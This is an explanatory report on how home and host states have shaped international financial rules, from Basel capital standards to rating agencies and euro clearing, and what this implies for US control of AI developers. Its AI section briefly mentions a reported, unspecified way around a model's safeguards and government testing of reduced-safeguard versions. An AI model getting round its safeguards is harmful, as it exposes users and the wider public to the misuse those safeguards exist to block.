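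Despite her emphasis on markets, Simmons agrees with Oatley and Nabors that the process wasn't really cooperative and that smaller centres might have preferred no new rule. The main difference is that Simmons treats the wish for access to New York and London as a market incentive, while Oatley and Nabors treat the risk of losing it as coercion. Both descriptions seem reasonable, since the banks wanted access for commercial reasons but governments controlled it. In the terms used for HSBC and OpenAI, the United States could use its power as a host state over Japanese banks because they needed offices in New York.

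In *Regulating Capital* (2007), David Singer explains why some regulators want an international standard. A regulator has to keep banks stable enough to avoid a crisis and competitive enough to avoid complaints from the industry. Usually it can do both, but a crisis makes this harder because legislators demand stricter rules while banks warn about foreign competition. If the regulator fails to satisfy both groups, the legislature may step in. An international standard can help the regulator satisfy both because it raises requirements for foreign rivals as well. This explanation fits the United States after 1982 and Britain, where the failure of Johnson Matthey Bankers in 1984 embarrassed the Bank of England. It also explains why Japan, which had no comparable crisis, didn't ask for a standard. Singer accounts for the initial demand for a standard, which Simmons's model leaves unexplained,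 but he says less about why reluctant countries comply.

Daniel Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), argues that international standards work when the great economic powers agree, and fail or remain partial when they don't. By great powers he means governments with very large domestic markets, chiefly the United States and the EU. If they agree with each other but not with the rest of the world, they write the rules in a small club and then press others to adopt them. The Basel Committee in 1988 looks a lot like such a club. The theory has more difficulty explaining the years before the 2008 crisis, when American and European regulators often cooperated even though the EU's growing role as a rule-maker should have made agreement harder.

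These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different steps. Singer best explains why American and British regulators wanted a standard, and Kapstein best explains where its content came from. Oatley and Nabors explain why Japan joined. Simmons explains why a hundred or so countries that weren't in the negotiations followed, and Drezner explains why the standard needed the other large economies' support to be credible. The explanations do conflict over whether Japan and the others were better off with the agreement than without one. The share-price evidence suggests that at least the owners of Japanese banks didn't lose.

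### The final part of Basel III

The same Committee completed Basel III in December 2017. Large banks can often use their own statistical models to calculate risk weights, and regulators had found that some models gave suspiciously low results. The new rules limited the use of models and set an "output floor":

risk-weighted assets = the larger of the model result and 72.5% of the result from the standard formulas

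If a bank's models give $60 billion and the standard formulas give $100 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At 8%, its required capital rises from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion. The package also included stricter market-risk rules, which apply mainly to banks' trading desks. The Committee had been revising those rules separately.

The Federal Reserve and the two other American bank regulators first proposed their version in July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It would have required affected bank holding companies to hold 16% more of the highest-quality capital, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Banks campaigned hard against it, even running television advertisements. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a revised version that would have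 raised the requirement for the largest banks by 9%. The regulators never formally proposed the revision, and after the presidential election that November it had little chance of being adopted.

Nearly all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee added to the pressure in December 2025, when they wrote to the regulators asking for rules that wouldn't restrict credit unnecessarily (*Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules*, 2025). Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, was already sympathetic. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (2026), she said the new version would remove overlapping requirements and "right-size calibrations to match actual risk".

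On 19 March 2026 the three regulators replaced their 2023 proposal with a new one. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law firm's memo, calls it the second full attempt to implement the 2017 agreement. The main new requirements would apply only to the largest and most international banks, whereas the 2023 version covered every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. Another law firm, Debevoise (2026), reports that the regulators expect the package and parallel changes to stress tests to reduce capital requirements modestly. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* estimates that, with all the recent American rules and proposals in place, different types of bank would need between 5.6% and 7.9% less Tier 1 capital.

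These percentages cover different groups of banks and different sets of rules, so subtracting one from another would be misleading. But the United States first proposed to implement an international agreement by raising capital requirements a lot, and now proposes to implement it as part of a package that lowers them. When the public comment period closed in June 2026, large banks were still asking for further changes, according to Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026).

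Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote before the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The investment writer Michael Gayed puts the vote on 10 December (2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). Under the March proposal, the final rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption (Fox Rothschild, *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*). If the regulators keep to this timetable, the American rules will start around the middle of 2027, more than four years after the agreed date.

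### Waiting for Washington

When EU lawmakers wrote the final Basel III rules into EU law in 2024, they let the European Commission postpone the market-risk part by up to two years if other major jurisdictions fell behind. The Commission used the first year almost immediately and the second in 2025. Both times it said European banks shouldn't face stricter trading rules than their American competitors.

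Britain went further. In January 2025 the PRA delayed the whole package from 2026 to 2027 because of uncertainty about American plans. Canada had introduced its rules early, but in February 2025 its regulator stopped raising the output floor, leaving it at 67.5%, and said it wanted to see what other countries would do.

| | Credit and operational risk | Market risk |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not final; Federal Reserve vote expected on 10 December 2026 | Same vote |
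| European Union | In force since January 2025 | Due in January 2027, after two postponements |
| United Kingdom | Due in January 2027 | Due in January 2027, with rules on banks' own models in January 2028 |

Simmons's model covers deregulation in the centre as well as new rules, and its two conditions fit this episode quite well. A bank can easily move a trading desk's business from London or Paris to New York, so European regulators had a strong incentive to copy the American delay. Stricter European rules would not have harmed the United States, so Washington had no reason to press anyone. Other countries followed the centre without being asked, as they did with accounting rules.

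The episode is harder to reconcile with her claim that a dominant centre prevents a race to the bottom. A dominant country can keep rules strict elsewhere by not responding to others' lax rules, but if its own banks and legislators persuade it to relax its rules, its influence can loosen rules elsewhere too. The episode is also hard to square with Singer's theory, under which Silicon Valley Bank's failure should have pushed legislators towards stricter rules, as the debt crisis did in 1983. Some Democrats did want stricter rules, but the banks' argument about credit and growth won.

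A dominant home state can therefore speed up or delay a standard for many other countries, and its domestic politics seem to mostly determine which. In 1983 Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, and within five years Japan and Germany had agreed to a common minimum. Forty years later Congress was more worried about banks holding too much, and regulators in Brussels and London postponed rules they had already written.

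The power to delay has limits, though. By September 2025, about twice as many of the Committee's members had adopted its new rules on credit and operational risk as had adopted its new rules on market risk. The United States had adopted none of them. One would expect this difference if regulators wait mainly when business can easily move abroad, as a trading desk can but a mortgage in Lyon can't. The market-risk rules are also unusually complicated, which may explain part of the difference.

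Basel II, agreed in 2004, also suggests that other countries wait for the United States only when it suits them. The United States hesitated then too, after a study by its regulators found that the new rules would reduce required capital at large banks by about 15%. The EU still applied Basel II in 2007 and 2008. The rules were likely to reduce many banks' requirements, so European banks had little to lose by going first. The EU did wait on the market-risk rules, which European banks expected to raise their costs.

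## How have other states changed the rules of foreign financial firms?

The EU waited for the United States on market-risk rules, but two decades earlier an EU law had led the SEC, the American securities regulator, to start supervising Wall Street's biggest investment banks as whole groups. The EU had no authority over the banks' New York headquarters, but as a host state it could set conditions for market access, or permission to sell in its territory. Host states have tried this several times since 1991, with results ranging from real changes in supervision to almost none.

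### BCCI and the right to refuse entry

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had offices in about 70 countries when regulators around the world seized it in July 1991, after years of fraud. Its holding company and one of its main banking subsidiaries were chartered in Luxembourg but did no banking there. Managers ran most of the business from London. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on the collapse, concludes that BCCI chose this structure to avoid regulation. Each supervisor saw only part of the bank, so BCCI could hide losses in the other parts.

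The Basel Committee had already asked supervisors to watch international banks as whole groups and to tell one another about problems. *International Banking* (1994), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that supervisors had not fully done either.

Congress had acted by then. In December 1991 it barred foreign banks from opening a branch anywhere in the United States without the Federal Reserve's approval. Under the U.S. Code's *12 USC 3105*, the Federal Reserve could approve a branch only if the bank's home authorities supervised the whole worldwide group. Seven months later the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out four similar rules for all host states:

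- A capable home authority should supervise the whole group.
- Both the home and the host authority should consent before a bank opens an office abroad.
- The home authority should be able to collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
- A host that isn't satisfied on any of these points may restrict the bank or keep it out.

Unlike the 1988 Accord, these rules were about who supervises banks. The Committee let host countries admit a poorly supervised bank only if they took full responsibility for supervising its local offices. The American law was stricter and at first had no such exception.

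The demand was aimed at governments, but the threatened penalty applied to their banks. Even a sound bank could not open a New York branch if its home country supervised banks poorly, so it had a reason to ask its government to improve.

The Federal Reserve used this power mainly by delaying applications. By January 1996 it had received 96, according to GAO's *Foreign Banks* (1996). It had approved 45, from banks in 23 countries, and was still reviewing 28. Banks had withdrawn 17, and the Federal Reserve had returned six, mostly because information was missing. It had not formally refused any, but the average application took more than a year. The Federal Reserve was more lenient with offices that only did marketing and research and couldn't take deposits. These offices received 18 of the 45 approvals.

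Opinions differed on how much the new rules would achieve. Zagaris (1992), in *Basle Committee on Banking Supervision Issues New Standards for International Bank Operations*, expected the main pressure to fall on small jurisdictions. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the rules did not significantly improve regulation because they had gaps that banks could use and would be hard to put into practice. The concern about putting them into practice was reasonable, since by 1996 the Basel Committee and a group of offshore supervisors had run into enough problems to need 29 further recommendations, published in *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996).

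But the pressure lasted and also affected large countries. Congress relaxed the law in 1996 so that the Federal Reserve could also admit a bank whose home authorities were still working towards full group supervision. China Merchants Bank opened a New York branch on this basis after the Federal Reserve approved it in 2007. In 2012, ICBC became the first Chinese bank that the Federal Reserve found to have full group supervision at home. China had many reasons to improve its bank supervision, and access to New York was probably one of them.

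### The conglomerates directive and Wall Street

The EU's Financial Conglomerates Directive of December 2002 set a similar requirement for large financial groups. If a foreign group had regulated subsidiaries in Europe, a European regulator had to check whether supervision in the group's home state was "equivalent", meaning good enough to stand in for the EU's own. The Federal Reserve already supervised American commercial banks at the group level. The SEC regulated the big investment banks' American brokerage subsidiaries, but nobody supervised the parent companies.

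Viñuales (2006), in *The International Regulation of Financial Conglomerates*, explains that if a regulator found a foreign firm's supervision was not equivalent to the EU's, it could apply the EU's group rules itself or make the firm set up a separate and costly holding company for its European business. According to the trade article *SEC capital rules proposals provoke heavy industry criticism*, European regulators threatened to "ring fence" American firms in this way. The firms' trade association then urged the SEC and the Treasury to make sure that the EU would accept the new American rules (*SEC rule on broker-dealers must be equivalent to the EU Directive*).

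The SEC published those rules in June 2004. If an investment bank volunteered for SEC supervision of its whole group, its brokerage subsidiary could use the bank's own statistical models to calculate its capital, which would often reduce the amount it needed. Merrill Lynch joined that December, and Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns followed in 2005.

The EU may not have caused all this. *SEC approves capital rules* quotes an SEC official as saying that "the rules were initiated for the US, and not Europe". But the same article says the SEC created them in response to the directive, and Viñuales largely agrees. The banks also had their own reasons to want the capital models. Perhaps the EU was the reason there was a group supervisor, while the SEC and the banks decided what it would do.

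The programme lasted four years. In March 2008 Bear Stearns nearly went bankrupt and had to sell itself to JPMorgan. In September Lehman failed, Merrill Lynch agreed to a sale to Bank of America, and the programme's other two banks became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then ended the programme, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". The SEC Office of Inspector General had just reviewed it in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC faults itself in Bear debacle*, the review's main finding was that SEC staff knew of "numerous, potential red flags" at Bear Stearns and did nothing to limit the risks.

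Cox's explanation seems incomplete. A bank could leave the programme at any time, but it would then have faced the European demand again, so it had a strong reason to stay. The inspector general's finding points to a different weakness, which is that the SEC had the information it needed about Bear Stearns and didn't act on it.

The EU changed the form of American supervision much more than its substance. Its committees found "broad equivalence", with some caveats, in July 2004, about two weeks after the SEC published its rules and five months before the first bank joined. They could judge the written rules but not how the SEC would use them. Britain's regulator, which handled most of the American groups, included enforcement among its four tests but kept its decisions confidential. In February 2008 two committees of European supervisors were still advising the European Commission on whether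 American supervision met the EU's aims (IWCFC and CEBS 2008). Viñuales had argued that equivalence could work better than identical rules because it takes enforcement into account. That is a good argument in principle, but a host can't easily observe enforcement in another country until something goes wrong. European supervisors also missed similar dangers in their own banks, so equivalence to European supervision was not a very high standard.

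### Rating agencies

The EU's regulation of credit rating agencies is the closest financial parallel to AI. Three firms, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, issue the great majority of the world's credit ratings, which are opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's and Moody's are American, while Fitch had headquarters in New York and London and, at the time, a French majority owner. Before 2008 all three gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later lost much of their value. The EU had relied on a voluntary international code of conduct for the agencies but replaced it with a binding regulation in 2009.

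An agency now had to register in the EU, manage its conflicts of interest, rotate its analysts and publish information about its methods. The threat worked through the agencies' users. European banks and insurers could use a rating for regulatory purposes only if it came from a registered agency or met one of two alternative tests. Suppose a bank lent €100 million to a company. Under the standard formulas of Basel II, the risk weight was 20% if the company had a very good rating and 100% if it had none:

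capital with a recognised rating = 100 × 0.2 × 0.08 = €1.6 million

capital without one = 100 × 1 × 0.08 = €8 million

A rating that the EU didn't recognise would therefore have lost much of its value to European banks, and companies would have had less reason to pay for it.

The EU offered two alternatives to direct registration for credit ratings made abroad. Under "endorsement", an agency's registered EU subsidiary could take responsibility for a rating colleagues in New York had produced, as long as American rules were as strict as the EU's. Under "certification", a smaller agency with no European office could apply to have its ratings accepted if the EU had found its home country's rules equivalent to EU rules.

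The three big credit rating agencies registered their European subsidiaries in 2011. That year a new EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), took over supervising them from national regulators. In March 2012 ESMA accepted American rules as strict enough for the subsidiaries to endorse ratings made in the United States. Without that decision, European banks would have lost the use of those ratings a few weeks later. Congress had tightened the American rules in 2010, mostly for domestic reasons, so the EU had little influence on the change.

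The EU gained direct power over the rating agencies' European operations. ESMA fined Fitch €5.1 million in 2019 and Moody's €3.7 million in 2021 for breaking the rules on conflicts of interest. These are small sums for such profitable companies, but European regulators had no comparable power over Bear Stearns under the SEC programme. However, the EU regulation forbids the authorities to interfere with the content of ratings, and Standard & Poor's downgraded France and eight other euro countries in January 2012, less than three months after registering. Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's still dominate the European market.

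Credit ratings, like AI models, are made abroad by a few mostly American firms and used in Europe. Endorsement could be a useful approach for AI because it makes a local company responsible for a foreign product. But the EU could make an unregistered rating nearly worthless by changing its own capital rules. Most people who use an AI model don't need a regulator to recognise its answers, so the EU would have to stop them from using it, which is harder.

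### Euro clearing in London

The EU has had less success with clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays one side if the other fails, so its own failure could bring down many banks at once. One London firm, LCH, does most of the clearing of interest rate derivatives in euros.

While Britain was a member, the EU could legislate for London. Hebert (2021, *Gamblers and Merchants*) finds it puzzling that the EU gained so much authority over privately traded derivatives after 2008, when about two-thirds of the trading happened in London or New York. He credits French and German officials who had long wanted tighter rules and used the crisis to get them. Britain's membership also mattered, because it gave those officials a vote on London's rules.

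Even then, the EU needed the right legal powers. In 2011 the European Central Bank said that clearing houses with a lot of euro business should move to the euro area. Britain sued, and in 2015 an EU court struck the policy down because the bank had no authority over clearing houses. In 2019 the EU passed a law that lets it refuse, as a last resort, to recognise a foreign clearing house for some or all of its services, which would stop European banks from using those services.

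The EU has not banned its banks from using London's clearing houses. After Brexit it gave the clearing houses temporary permission to keep serving EU firms, and it has extended this twice, most recently to June 2028. A ban would be expensive for European banks. Suppose a bank's trades at LCH, a London clearing house, would need €100 million of collateral if each were treated separately, but only €20 million if they were treated together, because losses on some would offset gains on others. If the bank had to move half of those trades to Frankfurt, it would lose part of this saving, while its American and Asian rivals could stay in London. In 2021 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, concluded that the costs of cutting off London's most important services outweighed the benefits. Since June 2025 the EU has instead required its larger traders to keep an active account at a clearing house in the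 EU and, if they trade enough, to clear a minimum number of trades there.

### Why market size is not enough

In 1988, the EU tried to use its already large banking market as leverage against the United States. American banks could offer almost any service in Europe, but American law stopped European banks from combining ordinary and investment banking in the United States or expanding freely across state lines. The EU's larger members wanted to give American banks access only if their own banks received equal treatment in the United States. According to Howarth and Quaglia in *The 'ebb and flow' of transatlantic regulatory cooperation in banking*, the United States threatened to retaliate and the EU dropped the demand.

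Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, explain why the EU was more successful later. They argue that a large market gives a government only potential power. To use it, the government needs "regulatory capacity", which is the ability to write rules, check whether firms follow them and punish those that don't. Their reasoning comes down to a simple comparison. A firm or a foreign government will give in if the expected cost of refusing is higher than the cost of complying:

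expected cost of refusing = value of market access × probability of losing it

If a firm earns €500 million a year in a host state and complying with the state's rules would cost it €50 million a year, it should comply once it thinks the chance of being excluded for not complying is above 10%. Market size mostly determines how much access is worth to the firm, and regulatory capacity determines how likely the firm is to lose that access if it doesn't comply.

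Bach and Newman divide capacity into three parts and multiply them:

regulatory capacity = expertise × coherence × legal power to punish

Coherence means that one body clearly speaks for the whole jurisdiction. Capacity is the product of the parts, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero, and a balanced regulator can have more capacity than a more expert one. If each part is scored out of ten, a regulator that scores 6, 6 and 6 has a capacity of 216, while one that scores 9, 9 and 2 has a capacity of 162.

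Their evidence from securities regulation is quite persuasive. Between 1983 and 1991, American stock markets went from almost five times the size of the main European ones to less than twice their size. If size were decisive, American influence should have fallen, but these were the years when the SEC was most successful at spreading its rules. European influence grew only around 2000, when relative size was barely changing. By then, however, every EU member had created an independent securities regulator, and these regulators had begun to act together. By 2005 the SEC had made several concessions to Europe, which is also a problem for Simmons's view of the United States as "hegemonic" in finance.

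Bach and Newman count the conglomerates directive among the EU's successes because they measured influence by whether American rules changed. The rules did change, but the new ones did little to make Bear Stearns safer, and the SEC programme collapsed three years after Bach and Newman wrote.

*Muscle Matters* (Posner and Quaglia, 2025) examines what happens when both sides have this capacity. It compares American and EU rules in eleven areas of finance, for a total of 22 sets of rules, and counts how many made it easy for firms to work across the Atlantic, for instance by accepting the other side's supervision. Only six did in 2014, but 18 did by 2020. The rules did not become noticeably weaker, which suggests that the banks' lobbying was not the main cause of the change.

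The most bitter dispute was over derivatives. After 2010 American regulators told foreign trading venues and clearing houses to register with them and follow American rules. The EU retaliated by refusing to recognise American clearing houses. Firms began to trade mostly with partners on their own side of the Atlantic, which neither the US nor the EU wanted. In 2016 the two agreed that each side's clearing houses could serve the other's market mainly under their home rules. A quieter dispute over insurance ended in a similar compromise. American states made foreign reinsurers (firms that insure insurance companies) post collateral, and the EU threatened not to treat American supervision as equivalent. In 2017 the two sides agreed to exchange relief from the collateral rules for EU acceptance of American supervision.

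Posner and Quaglia conclude that two powers that are similarly able to exclude each other's firms will try to impose their rules, fail, and then compromise. They trace only these two disputes in detail, so the pattern is less certain in the other areas. The compromise also did little to spread rules, because the EU won easier access for its firms but the United States did not adopt EU rules.

### When host leverage worked

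The cases differ in whether the host had the power to exclude and in who would have suffered if it had.

| Host and demand | Legal power to exclude | Who exclusion would hurt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: group supervision of foreign banks | Yes, for new offices | Mostly the foreign banks | Lasting condition of entry |
| EU: group supervision of investment banks | Partial: could impose its own rules or a separate holding company | Mostly the American banks | New programme, weakly enforced |
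| EU: registration of rating agencies | Yes, for regulatory uses | The agencies and European banks | Direct supervision and fines |
| United States and EU: each other's derivatives firms | Yes, on both sides | Both | Each accepted the other's rules |
| EU: euro clearing to leave London | Only since 2019 | Mostly European banks | Small compulsory accounts |

Demands on foreign firms worked best when the firms needed the host's market more than the host needed the firms. The Federal Reserve could keep a foreign bank waiting for a year because New York had many other banks, whereas the EU has no quick replacement for LCH. Rating agencies were in between. European banks depended on the agencies' ratings, which may be why the EU offered endorsement and then accepted American rules shortly before the deadline.

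It also helped if the home government could comply easily and had little reason to retaliate. The SEC could create its programme without a new law, and the investment banks were asking for it. In the derivatives dispute, each side had firms that the other could punish. The EU had no rating agency of similar size for Washington to target in return, though Washington could have retaliated elsewhere in finance.

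These conditions were enough to change written rules, but to change how firms behaved, the host state also had to be able to check compliance itself. ESMA could inspect a rating agency's European offices and fine it, but under the conglomerates directive European regulators left supervision of Bear Stearns to the SEC.

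## What can the United States and China make their AI developers do?

Home-state control is a government's legal and practical power to direct what firms on its territory build, release and export. A home state can act before a model reaches customers anywhere, while a host state can set conditions for selling the model in its territory.

Governments can use this power to impose safety duties, such as testing models or reporting accidents. They can also use it to see or use a model before others can, or to deny access to others, including foreign governments and companies. If a US rule makes a model safer, users in Kenya usually benefit too. Early access mostly helps the government that gets it, and being denied access can leave Kenya worse off.

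### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Only a small group of cyber-defence partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which the company considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was open to the public. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a memo by the law firm Mayer Brown. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

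Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

American export controls mostly work through published rules and lists, but officials can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately and with immediate effect that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal website. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm memo, describes the Anthropic case as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

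Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick warned of that risk for China, Russia and other "countries of concern", according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

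Officials gave journalists a more specific reason. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said that another company had told the government it could get around the models' safeguards, and that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government's own systems were better defended. The company that had warned the government was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

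The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. International partners had to wait, and the EU got access to Mythos later. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

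According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick said he lifted the controls because Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

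Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail on what the company offered. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. For future models with major national security implications, the company promised the government expanded early access, plus staff and computing power for testing and research. It also promised to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them.

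Within 18 days, the government had denied foreigners access and used that denial as leverage to get selected American organisations access first and to obtain promises on both safety and early access.

### The arguments over the order

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, defended the order. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the flaw and that the government had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. In his account, Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety, which left export controls as a last resort. Anthropic had spent months warning about Mythos's hacking abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports one cybersecurity researcher's remark that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition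 will eventually find a government that believes it. If officials really expected hostile intelligence services to exploit the flaw within days, they had good reason not to wait for Congress.

Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed nothing unique to Mythos. In its tests, several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, according to iTnews. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

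Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were its main concern. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Export controls were also a strange remedy. They sort users by nationality, but an American criminal can exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreign spy. The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, who lost access only because the company couldn't tell which users were American. Rozenshtein points out that such controls can also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" because the same administration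 supported selling advanced chips to China while barring British users from American models.

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the security of frontier models and no proportionate remedy when it finds a problem. This criticism seems the most useful because it applies even if the government was right about Fable 5. A developer trying to avoid another such order would not know how strong its safeguards had to be.

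### Is using a model an export?

The order's legality depends largely on whether someone in another country who uses Fable 5 receives controlled technology. If a person in the United States gives controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law can treat this as an export to the foreign national's home country. This "deemed export" requires a "release" of the technology. But a Fable user receives only answers, not the model's weights, which are the numbers needed to run a copy.

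Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is a considerable stretch to call that a release. The department said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology did not count as one. It had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

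The government's best reply is probably to point to "distillation", in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Some of the technology would then leave the country without the weights. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code.

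Rozenshtein finds the legal basis more plausible. He suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole and didn't mention particular answers. It also covered every foreign person in the world, although one of its two legal grounds concerned military intelligence in a few countries. On 23 June an American customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. Lutnick withdrew it a week later.

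A federal court has already limited another use of home-state control against Anthropic. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal judge struck down the designation in August, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). A second designation, under a different law, was still before an appeals court in early September. The government was trying to remove a developer's safety limits, so more home-state control doesn't always mean stricter standards.

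Anthropic's relations with the administration had improved by then, and Lutnick told Axios, "They've done what we asked." Although the company was worth nearly a trillion dollars, it had strong reasons to cooperate because the government could switch off its newest product.

### Early access without a formal licence

Before the dispute, the government had mostly gained access to models by agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks. It made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can test a model before and after release, and developers may give it versions with reduced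 safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can use these versions to see what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

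Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a more general process. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models are "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified test of their hacking abilities. The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

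All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. But this covers only the new process, and another part of the order preserves departments' existing legal powers. Lutnick could therefore use export controls ten days later without contradicting the order's wording, though doing so seemed to go against its spirit.

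The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps in a voluntary process. Major developers might not take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

OpenAI's next release suggests that developers will take part, at least while they remember what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It had planned an open launch but limited access at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

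On 4 August officials met leading AI companies at the White House, and the companies agreed to a framework for carrying out the executive order. The administration decided not to publish the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its terms, based on press reports and people familiar with the process. To be covered, a model must be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined the last two conditions. Open-weight models appear to be exempt. During the review the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit access by the developer's employees.

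In September, 28 organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework, according to the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They accepted that some details might need to stay secret, but argued that the public should know the standards and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

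### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects that Congress hasn't authorised this system, and that a president could secretly use it to favour political allies or punish critics. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime", so the charge doesn't come only from the administration's political opponents.

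The administration responds that participation is voluntary and that the executive order explicitly avoids licensing. An official told Axios that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". Sacks had pushed for a voluntary order because he feared that a licensing system would let the largest developers shape the rules to keep out competitors. In the administration's view, the action against Anthropic was an emergency measure against one company.

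As the administration says, a developer that ignores the process breaks no rule, but the threat of an export order gives it a reason to comply. For example, if a worldwide shutdown would cost a developer $600 million and a month's delay would cost $30 million, it should accept the delay when refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than five percentage points. After June 2026, many developers would probably expect a larger increase than that.

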